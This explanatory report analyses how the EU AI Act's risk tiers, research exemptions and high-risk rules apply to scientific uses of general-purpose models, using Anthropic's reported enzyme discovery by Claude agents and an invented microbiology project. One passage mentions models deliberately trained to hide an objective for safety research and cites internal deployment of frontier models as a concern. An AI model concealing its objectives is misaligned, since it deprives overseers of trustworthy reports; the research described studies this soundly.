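# Classifying scientific uses of general-purpose AI models under risk-tiered regulation

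## What risk-tiered rules sort, and why open-ended science is hard to sort

Risk-tiered regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) puts heavy legal duties on uses that lawmakers consider dangerous, and light duties or none on the rest. The European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the first comprehensive law of this kind. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its tiers depend mostly on what people use an AI system for. That suits a product with one job, such as software that ranks job applicants. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the model can do many different tasks and developers build it into many products. The fit is worst in open-ended research, where a scientist asks the model a question and nobody yet knows what the answer will be useful for.

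### Four tiers for uses, separate rules for models

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine practices that the law bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (since 2 December 2026) systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

The next tier down covers high-risk uses, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system is high-risk if it forms part of a product that EU law already regulates, as AI in robot-assisted surgery may, or if it has a use that the Act lists, such as sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. Its provider must run risk-management and quality-management processes and, before release, put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements.

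The third tier carries only transparency duties. For example, providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial. Everything else falls into the lowest tier, where the Act imposes almost no duties. This tier includes most AI systems, and would normally include a program that helps biologists search bacterial DNA. Providers and professional users in every tier must help their staff understand the AI they work with, but since July 2026 they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

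The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such chapter, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. *AI Act* describes the law as regulating systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". Providers of general-purpose models must generally document them, publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. The top tier, systemic-risk models, is reserved for models of exceptional capability or reach. Their providers must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

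Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a firm builds and sells a recruitment tool based on another company's general-purpose model, the model rules apply to the company that trained the model and the high-risk rules apply to the firm.

### The terms that decide who owes what

The definitions are in Article 3 of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* reprints. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A model is the trained core that does the inferring, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface or tools. Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model in this sense, while the chat window a chemist uses to question it is an AI system.

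A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. A university that buys a chatbot for its staff is a deployer, and one that builds its own is probably a provider as well.

Most of a provider's duties apply when it releases a system or model, which the Act says can happen in two ways. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use, "for its intended purpose". Only systems can be put into service, so a laboratory that trains a model without building it into a system or releasing it has done neither.

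Intended purpose matters more than any other term in the scheme. It means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider therefore decides the intended purpose, and anyone who reads those documents can work out the tier before the system runs. In 2026 the EU gave the term a larger role by narrowing what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

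The Act allows for purposes that change. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change after release that affects a system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. But the rule depends on an assessed purpose, and a research assistant in the lowest tier never had one.

### The dates now in force

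The Act applies in stages, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates of several. The Parliament voted on this amendment on 16 June 2026, as its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The adoption date that European Parliament Research gives, 29 May, therefore cannot be right. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

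| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and penalties, but no fines yet for model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; the marking duty for content generators already on the market before August |
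| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The dates for the high-risk rules slipped because the supporting standards were late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. As of December 2026, the rules that sort models by capability have applied for sixteen months, while the rules for high-risk uses are at least a year away. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautioned organisations against reading the delay as a general pause. That caution is clearly correct for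 suppliers of general-purpose models.

### A discovery with no known use

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents a single brief, which was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. Without human input, they gathered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

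An agent made the find while following a side path. As it read raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, stored guide sequences direct an enzyme to the DNA it should cut.

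The evidence for what the enzyme system does is mostly its resemblance to known systems. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into distinct short RNAs, which suggests that they have a function. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it edits genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown after it was edited on 7 October.

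Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who kept unpublished drafts of his University of Copenhagen dissertation on a private Claude account, told CNN that the result is "essentially the same finding" as his own. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company implied.

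Now try to put the search in a tier. Anthropic supplies Claude for general use, so the provider's documents do not help much. The scientists' brief was a purpose of sorts, but hunting for bacterial and viral enzymes is not among the high-risk uses. The lowest tier looks right, and on the facts of September it probably was: no patient was involved, and Anthropic's laboratory handles no pathogens that infect humans. (The Act also exempts AI that somebody develops solely for scientific research, though a commercial general-purpose model is an awkward candidate for that.)

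The answer covers little. If ART turns out to edit genes, the benefit and the danger will come from the enzyme, which is not an AI system, so the tier of the software that found it would not change. This is not unusual in biology. According to Anthropic's announcement, researchers first encountered restriction enzymes as part of bacterial immune systems, found the enzyme behind much modern diagnostics in a bacterium from a Yellowstone hot spring, and noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat sequence. The uses came later, often from other people.

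*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a similar limit in genome mining. Standard software sorts sequences by features that researchers choose in advance, so "anomalies that fall outside those features go undetected". The preprint presents agents as a remedy because they may notice things nobody told them to look for. A legal list of uses is also a set of features chosen in advance. The better agents are at going beyond their brief, the less a regulator can learn from the brief.

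The search may have been less open-ended than it appears. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, called such systems good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If he is right, the researchers knew fairly clearly what they wanted, and someone could have written down a more exact purpose than the published account suggests, though that purpose would have applied to the search and not to its results.

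### Sorting by use and sorting by capability

Sorting by use requires knowing before release who will use the system, on whom and for what purpose. When those facts are available, this is the better method because the harm depends on them. The same model can proofread a letter or reject a mortgage application, and only the second can prevent someone from buying a home. The method also leaves harmless uses alone. But it relies on the provider's description of the system's purpose, and the provider of a general-purpose model can truthfully name almost any purpose.

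Regulators can sort models by capability without forecasting how they will be used. They need to know what a model can do, or have a proxy such as the number of computing operations used in training, which the developer knows before the model has any customers. But this method is blunt, because the same duties apply whether a historian or a virologist uses the model, and they fall on the company that supplies it, not on the laboratory that uses it. Capabilities can also surprise the people who build the model. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's ability to spot repeats to signals inside Claude Mythos 5, the version they used, that respond to repeated DNA, but they did so after the agents had already displayed that ability.

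The 2026 amendment's ban on sexual deepfakes falls in between. It covers systems whose providers intend them to make such images, and any system where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against them. An all-purpose image generator can therefore fall in the top tier even if its provider never intended it to make such images. Lawmakers could draft that clause because they could name the harmful output. In biology they could perhaps name a few harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a known pathogen, but they could not name a finding that nobody has made yet.

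### An invented project

A hypothetical microbiology group at an EU university is looking for antibacterial enzymes, proteins that kill bacteria. It pays for access to a commercial general-purpose model and sets it up as a research agent that reads papers, writes and runs code, searches protein databases and returns a ranked list of candidates.

After some months the group wants a model better suited to these proteins. It picks an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The original developer used 3×10²⁴ computing operations to train it. The group fine-tunes the model, training it further on the group's own data, with another 2×10²¹ operations, about 1/1,500 of the original amount. It posts the new weights online for anyone to use and passes its best candidates to a drug company. Then a member of the group realises that one of the results might help somebody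 who wanted to do harm.

The company that sells the model is a provider, and the group is a deployer supervised by its national authority. (The 2026 amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but leaves outside deployers to the member states.) The group has also connected the model to databases and tools. If that amounts to developing a new system, the group is a provider too, because it has put that system into service for its own use.

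Fine-tuning raises the same doubt about the model, because so little extra training may not make the group the provider of a new one. Giving the weights away does not settle this, since a provider need not charge for its model. The drug company receives a set of enzymes and the data on them, not an AI system, so the handover by itself is not a release under the Act. The tiers for uses do not cover the worrying result. The Act deals with misuse of biology mainly through duties on the companies that supply the most capable models, and those duties do not apply to the group that now holds the result.

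## Deciding whether the research exemption applies

Before the microbiology group works out which tier its search falls in, it has to check whether the AI Act covers the search. Two paragraphs of Article 2 exempt research. Article 2(6), the research exemption, excludes "AI systems or AI models, including their output ...". Article 2(8), the pre-market exemption, excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a provider releases them.

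The exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are easy to confuse. Article 2(6) covers finished AI for as long as people use it only for science. Article 2(8) covers building and testing AI, including AI that a company intends to sell, until its release. A university that trains a network to read cell images relies on Article 2(8) during training and on Article 2(6) once its biologists start using the network. A company training a customer-service chatbot can rely only on Article 2(8).

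Work under either exemption falls outside the whole Act, including the bans, which gives courts a reason to read the exemptions narrowly. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue for a narrow reading where banned systems are concerned. They reason that lawmakers put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when they drew up the bans, so a laboratory should have very little room to build a banned system, even to study it. A laboratory that experiments on a banned system made elsewhere may have none, because its maker did not develop it for science.

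### The wording of Article 2(6)

The words "specifically developed" exclude general-purpose models. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, takes them to mean AI built to order solely for science. Recital 25, reprinted in the online AI Act Explorer, supports this reading by keeping "any other AI system" under the Act even if people use it for research. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but are not binding.) Anthropic developed Claude for general use, so on this reading the exemption does not cover Claude even when a biologist uses it only for biology.

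Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, worked through four medical cases:

| Case | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory | Yes | Science was the purpose of both the building and the use |
| A hospital's research unit builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care | No | The use goes beyond research |
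| A university buys a company's lung cancer system and uses it only for research | No | The company did not build it solely for research |
| Developers of a melanoma detector decide midway to finish it for research only, and do so | Unclear | "Sole purpose" may or may not cover the whole period of development |

The third case decides the question for most purchases. A general-purpose model could qualify for the exemption only in unusual circumstances, for example if a public consortium trained one for scientists and let nobody else use it.

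The melanoma case is harder. Read literally, the wording counts against the developers because they did not begin with science alone in mind, but Meszaros and colleagues think that result would be illogical. They also consider the reverse case, in which a research system turns out to have commercial value, and ask whether it loses the exemption retroactively. The natural answer is no, because somebody who later supplies the system for another purpose puts it into service again, and the Act can apply from that date.

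The phrase "put into service" narrows the exemption further. Wernick and Meding conclude that it limits Article 2(6) to AI that a laboratory uses in-house or hands directly to a research collaborator. The article does not mention placing on the market, so a laboratory that publishes its system may lose the protection. Meszaros and colleagues treat placing on the market and putting into service as alternatives, which is more generous than the text. The wording is also inconsistent about models. Under the Act's definitions only a system can be put into service, yet Article 2(6) exempts models "put into service". Wernick and Meding attribute this to the legislators' inconsistent use of "system" and "model".

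Pistillo applies "sole purpose" to both stages, so science must be the only reason for building the system and the only reason for using it. Kostov (2026) points out that even a full exclusion from a law can seem to protect scientific freedom too little, and that this one seems to because it separates research done solely for science from research with a product in view. The exemption does not depend on who employs the scientist, at least on paper. Article 2(6) does not mention commerce, and Wernick and Meding cite commentary that would let a company unit such as Google Health qualify in some circumstances.

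The exemption is harder to apply to mixed projects. Meszaros and colleagues note that some funders require universities to involve a company, even in research with no foreseeable application. Many investigators cannot tell whether their work will have an application.

The words "including their output" extend the exemption to the predictions, text or rankings that an exempt system produces. They are probably there because of Article 2(1)(c), which brings providers and deployers outside the EU under the Act if people in the EU use their system's output. Without them, a laboratory in Boston could run an exempt system and still come under the Act by emailing the results to colleagues in Lyon. The output is exempt only if the system itself qualifies, and science is no longer the system's only purpose once a doctor starts using its output to treat patients.

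### A science-only system built on a general-purpose model

Few laboratories train a large model from scratch. Most build a system around a commercial or open model, so whether the research exemption covers their work depends largely on whether that system can qualify when the model inside it cannot.

Pistillo does not settle whether a system built for science can be exempt when its underlying general-purpose model is not, but points to the word "or" in "AI systems or AI models". If lawmakers meant the two as alternatives, each can qualify separately. A system that a laboratory built solely for science would then be exempt, even though the model's developer made the model for everyone and the model itself is not exempt. Pistillo notes that another chapter of the same commentary, on Article 2 as a whole, takes a different view.

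There is a reasonable case against assessing a system separately from its model. Most of what a system can do comes from the model it contains, so it is odd to call the system "specifically developed" for science when the model was not. Recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research. Separate assessment could also let a firm claim the exemption by putting a thin interface on a commercial chatbot and selling it as a scientific instrument.

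No court has ruled on the point, but assessing the laboratory's system separately from the underlying model still seems the better reading. Exempting the system does not release the model's provider from its obligations, because separate rules cover the model. A thin interface to a chatbot would probably not qualify anyway, because adding one is hardly developing a system specifically for science. And if a general-purpose component disqualified every system built on it, the exemption would cover only AI that scientists train themselves, a strange outcome for a law meant, according to its preamble, to respect freedom of science.

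Pistillo argues that Recital 109 does not extend the research exemption to models merely because they are used for science. The recital excuses people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties of model providers. Read literally, the "or" would make scientific use enough, but this would contradict Article 2(6), which requires a model to be both developed and used for science. Pistillo cites seven judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, from *Nilsson* in 1998 to *Secab* in 2026, for the rule that a recital cannot derogate from the articles of the law it introduces. The articles are binding and the recitals explain them, so a recital can help a court choose between two possible meanings of an article but cannot create an exemption that the article does not provide.

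The recital may be harmless if read narrowly, because a scientist who only uses someone else's model is not its provider and never owed a provider's duties. It would matter more to a scientist who modifies a model, and in that case any exemption has to come from Article 2(6).

### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, and neither does most other EU law. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* traces special treatment for research back to a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights, and finds little formal definition since. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, does define "scientific research and development", though only for its own purposes. Wyber's (2026) claim in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions is therefore slightly too strong.

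Pistillo borrows from REACH because, like the AI Act, it distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products and processes. REACH treats scientific research more lightly. To count as scientific, the work must be experimentation, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" and involve less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency considers conditions controlled when a laboratory has procedures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance and its release into the environment. Product-oriented work is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The agency gives the example of scaling up production in a pilot plant.

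Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose, and applies them to research about AI itself. Model organisms pass both tests. Researchers deliberately train these models to misbehave, for instance by hiding an objective, so they can study the fault in a contained setting. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a model performs, usually passes as well. Training methods that patch weaknesses in a company's current systems fail the purpose test, as does work to use its processors more efficiently.

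Neither the scale test nor the purpose test transfers cleanly to AI. A very large project can still be plainly scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Purpose is hard to determine because a finding that starts as pure science may end up in the next commercial model. "Controlled conditions" is the most useful part of the borrowed wording. Laboratory work is treated lightly because an accident there should harm fewer people, and a regulator can check whether conditions are controlled without guessing at anyone's motives.

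By contrast, under Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include applied research, technological development and privately funded work. A drug company that screens compounds in its own laboratory would easily pass this test but might well fail the purpose test from REACH.

A broad definition of research that is sensible under the GDPR may be too loose for the AI Act, which gives researchers a larger exemption. The GDPR gives scientists some relief from particular rules and requires safeguards in return. Where it applies, Article 2(6) of the AI Act lifts the entire Act and requires no safeguards of its own, though Recital 25 reminds researchers to follow ethical and professional standards. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, find that the GDPR's research rules have worked poorly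 in practice, especially for small institutions and in health research, and expect the same problems under the AI Act.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, as a new Article 4(38). The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act, and it had not been adopted when Wyber wrote in September 2026. Wyber expects the definition, if adopted, to become a reference point for other laws, though it would not bind anyone who interprets the AI Act.

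The Act's contrast between scientific and product-oriented research is also unclear. Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", which suggests that the product in question is the AI. On that reading, a laboratory that uses AI to look for a drug is not doing product-oriented research in the recital's sense, even though it hopes to develop a product. Wernick and Meding read the recital more strictly and would deny the exemption to any AI that people may use for product-oriented research. The difference matters a great deal in biology, especially to drug companies.

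### Building and testing before release

Article 2(8) is simpler because it does not depend on why anyone is building the system. A company can rely on it while developing a product, provided that the company obeys other EU law and does not release the system. Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) confirms that the Act does not apply until a provider releases something, rather than creating an exception. It is unclear which stages the exemption covers. Pistillo lists planning, initial training and later fine-tuning as candidates, and thinks it could include all of them or only some.

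The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and sets requirements such as consent from participants and approval from the authorities. It does not separately define "real world conditions".

Meszaros and colleagues consider the borderline case of a device that sits in a hospital room, records consultations and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where a model makes predictions that no doctor sees. They think this may already be real-world testing if the developer intends the system for diagnosis, but may still count as development if the device is there only to check the hardware or the data connection. Bizzaro and Napolitano would end the exemption as soon as anyone uses a system in a real environment with real data. Their rule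 is clearer, but if it covered every use of real data, much ordinary laboratory work would lose the exemption.

The definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 repeats this exclusion but adds the words "sole purpose". Wernick and Meding ask how prototyping, which normally leads to a product, can fit a phrase that elsewhere means science alone. The simplest answer is that in Recital 97 the phrase covers all the listed activities together, so a developer may combine them but may not also use the model to run its business.

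### Models that developers keep for themselves

The hardest case for both exemptions is a model that a company finishes and uses but does not release. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only the organisation that developed the model or system can use it. It may last for months or be permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. One important internal use is research on the next generation of AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate such research as a source of systemic risk.

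Pistillo bases the case for applying the Act mainly on its definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU and does not require outside customers. A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent would therefore have put a system into service. If the agent runs in California, the Act may still apply when European staff use its output.

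It is harder to show that the Act covers the model inside the agent, because Article 2(1) applies to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a model is treated as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that exempting internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would be perverse, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal tools and miss its most capable ones.

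The case against treating internal use as "placing on the market" starts from ordinary language, in which a model used only within the organisation that built it is not on a market. Pistillo himself doubts the broadest reading, which would make the phrase mean almost the same as "putting into service". Recital 97 also exempts providers from the model duties when they use their own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

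Another weak point in his argument is that he will not let Recital 109 widen an exemption, yet he lets Recital 97 extend the reach of the model rules. He implies that a recital may clarify a definition, and that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting any article. That defence is plausible, but it is less secure than his case on internal systems, which rests on the text of the articles.

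If the Act does apply inside companies, Article 2(6) exempts few models. A small model that a company trains to study deception, and uses for nothing else, would probably be exempt. A frontier model that both writes production code and designs experiments would not be, because it has more than one purpose. A frontier model used only to speed up work on the company's next product would not be exempt either, unless a court decides that all AI research is scientific.

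These arguments now matter in practice. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules to incidents in AI laboratories.

### The loophole and the missing guidance

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, warned in 2023 that the exemption could become a tool for regulatory arbitrage, in which organisations arrange their work to fall under lighter rules. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), the announcement of a seminar she gave, sets out the argument that the draft Act took too little account of research that many public and private bodies carry out together, leaving gaps through which any of them might avoid their duties. The final text is stricter in that a company that switches to commercial use can no longer rely on a research purpose, but a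 laboratory still decides for itself whether it qualifies.

Meszaros and colleagues describe some hypothetical ways to exploit the exemption. A Belgian company could collect data at home and pay a firm in India to test the resulting model on patients there. Developers could claim to work in a simulation while feeding live data into it. They could also divide one diagnostic product into three systems and submit the harmless one for approved real-world testing, while officially keeping the two diagnostic ones in the laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that these schemes would work if the results affected people in the EU. They also worry that a strict regulator could treat honest research as commercial and drive it abroad.

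Michèle Finck, who holds the chair in law and AI at the University of Tübingen, reached a similar view in a 2025 article, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. According to the university's summary, the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers do not know when their work falls outside the Act, and the safe space legislators intended may not exist. Finck asked for interpretive guidance.

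In its late-2025 proposal to amend the Act, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission promised further guidance. Wernick and Meding report that this was to cover the practical application of Articles 2(6) and 2(8), with medical research as the urgent case. The European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice from 30 January, announced guidance for 2026 on high-risk classification, transparency and incident reporting, but mentioned the research exemptions only as something that stakeholders had requested guidance on.

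Six months later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) collected the latest guidance, including draft guidelines on high-risk classification from 19 May and guidelines on general-purpose AI. Neither set is about the research exemptions. The promised guidance does not seem to have appeared by then, and may not have appeared since. A laboratory that plans to rely on either exemption should first ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

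### The microbiology group's agent and its model

The group's purchased agent probably does not qualify. If the group subscribed to a vendor's research agent and adjusted the settings, it is in the same position as the university that bought the lung cancer system. The vendor did not build the agent solely for science, and the group's good intentions do not change that.

The group has a better argument if connecting the model to databases and tools made a new system, because it developed that system for its own research. The argument then depends on Pistillo's reading of "or" and on whether the group always meant to give its best candidates to the drug company. If it did, Wernick and Meding's strict reading of "sole purpose" would probably defeat the argument. If "product" means an AI product, an enzyme does not count against the group.

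Whether the exemption applies makes little difference here, because the agent would normally sit in the lowest tier anyway, so it is sensible to assume that the Act applies. The exemption would be worth arguing about if the same group built something with a high-risk use.

The fine-tuned model has a stronger claim to exemption. While the group trains and tests it, Article 2(8) covers the work. Article 3(63) supports the same conclusion, since nobody has yet placed this version on the market. Once the group uses the model in its agent, Article 2(6) becomes the relevant exemption, and whether it applies depends on whether the fine-tuned version is a new model. If it is, the group developed it specifically for its own science, as the exemption requires. If so little extra training leaves it the same model with slightly different weights, then the original developer made it for general use and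 it doesn't qualify.

Recital 97 is a fallback, because ranking enzymes for one's own experiments looks like a purely internal process. That becomes doubtful if the drug company starts paying for the rankings, since the model may then be essential to a service for that company.

The group can strengthen its case with little effort by writing down, before the work starts, what the system is for, who may use it and what it will do with the results. "Sole purpose" is largely a question of evidence, and a dated protocol is much better evidence than a recollection. However, a protocol will not help with the group's next step, posting the weights online for anyone to use. By doing so, the group may be placing a model on the market, which ends the protection of Article 2(8) and falls outside the words of Article 2(6).

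## Deciding whether a scientific use is high-risk

A laboratory that cannot rely on a research exemption has to determine whether its AI system is high-risk. Article 6 of the AI Act defines that category using two lists, the product-safety laws in Annex I and the sensitive uses in Annex III. Most laboratory software falls under neither list, but a system may be covered if the laboratory uses it to employ people, teach students, study patients or run dangerous machines.

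The fullest account of how to apply Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark.

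### AI in regulated products

Under Annex I, a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The annex lists laws on machinery, lifts, toys, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, among others.

Medical devices are the high-risk category that matters most to scientists. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and most diagnostic software needs an independent check. A program sold to hospitals for finding lung tumours is therefore high-risk. A program that counts cells in a dish for a biologist has no medical purpose, even if it runs on much the same model. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples taken from the body) also excludes products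 sold for research use only.

Annex I can apply to automated laboratories through their equipment. The European Commission gives examples of safety components that would be familiar in many of them: a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell, a gas monitor that triggers a shutdown, and software that predicts runaway pressure and starts protective measures. The draft also covers systems that have some other purpose but would endanger people if they failed. Software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient counts if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. By the same logic, software that raises the yield of a pressurised reactor could count if an error might burst the vessel, while software that only books time on the reactor would not.

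The classification is less clear when a laboratory lets a general-purpose agent operate a reactor. The Commission accepts that an add-on or a remote service can be a safety component, so the agent need not be built into the reactor. But it must be part of the product, or its provider must intend it to be. An agent that the reactor's manufacturer sells as an upgrade could easily meet that test. One that a postdoc connects to the reactor probably does not, although it may be more dangerous. The July 2026 amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component, so the Commission will have to check its examples against the new wording.

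### Going down the list of uses

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive.

Biometrics is the area where a research method can itself be high-risk. The entries cover systems that identify people remotely, infer sensitive traits from their bodies or behaviour, or infer their emotions. One of the Commission's examples, which a neurologist might well build, is a system that records how patients walk and classifies their disease as early or advanced. Another tracks game players' faces and posture to measure excitement and frustration, as many psychology experiments do. The entries don't cover systems that estimate age, detect fatigue or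 judge the mood of a typed text. Emotion recognition in schools and workplaces is banned except for medical or safety reasons, so a psychologist who wants software to infer pupils' emotions from their faces in class needs the research exemption. Classifying the system as high-risk would not lift the ban.

In education, classification depends on whether the system affects a student's result. Software that marks work counting towards a degree or watches students during an exam is high-risk, but software that comments on drafts or checks finished essays for plagiarism is not. The Commission also excludes a system that researchers and policymakers use to study trends in educational attainment, because it makes no decisions about individual students.

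Universities and institutes are ordinary employers under Annex III. Systems that screen, score or rank job applicants are high-risk, as are systems that managers use to evaluate staff or decide on promotion or dismissal. These systems remain high-risk even if a committee makes the final choice, because the Commission regards human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the list. Systems for assessing doctoral applicants could come under education or employment, depending on whether the place is a job. The Commission puts apprentices recruited by a firm under employment, which suggests that salaried doctoral posts belong there too.

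Annex III does not mention research funding. Software that scores grant proposals seems to fall outside it, since the software assesses a document rather than a person. However, the Commission warns that software for assessing freelancers' bids becomes high-risk if it in effect selects the person. Awarding a fellowship that pays one named scientist's salary is close to selecting a person, so a funder that uses AI to rank fellowship applications should probably assume that this use is high-risk.

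The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission would limit the entry to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so it would not cover a university group that models the power grid. If a group supplies such an operator with software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, the software becomes high-risk. Software that forecasts electricity demand does not, because it has no direct safety function. The entry also excludes safety components for nuclear energy production.

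The other four areas mostly concern public bodies and companies that make decisions about individuals. Scientists are usually affected as suppliers, for example by building a forensic tool for the police. A political scientist who tests during a live campaign whether a chatbot can change people's votes would also come close to being covered by the entry on influencing elections.

No entry on the high-risk list covers chemistry, biology or AI research as such, so a system is not high-risk merely because it designs proteins, proposes ways to make a toxic compound or writes the training code for the next model. The entries mainly concern decisions that affect people's lives and failures in services they depend on. The high-risk duties suit those dangers because they deal with matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The worry with a chemistry assistant is that someone could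 use a correct answer to cause harm, and better accuracy would increase that danger. The Act addresses it, if at all, through the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

### The derogation for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

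- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that a teacher has already given.
- It improves the result of finished human work, such as an exam paper that it checks for ambiguous questions.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing and translating applicants' documents.

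The derogation does not apply to regulated products under Annex I. The provider decides whether the derogation applies, but it must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

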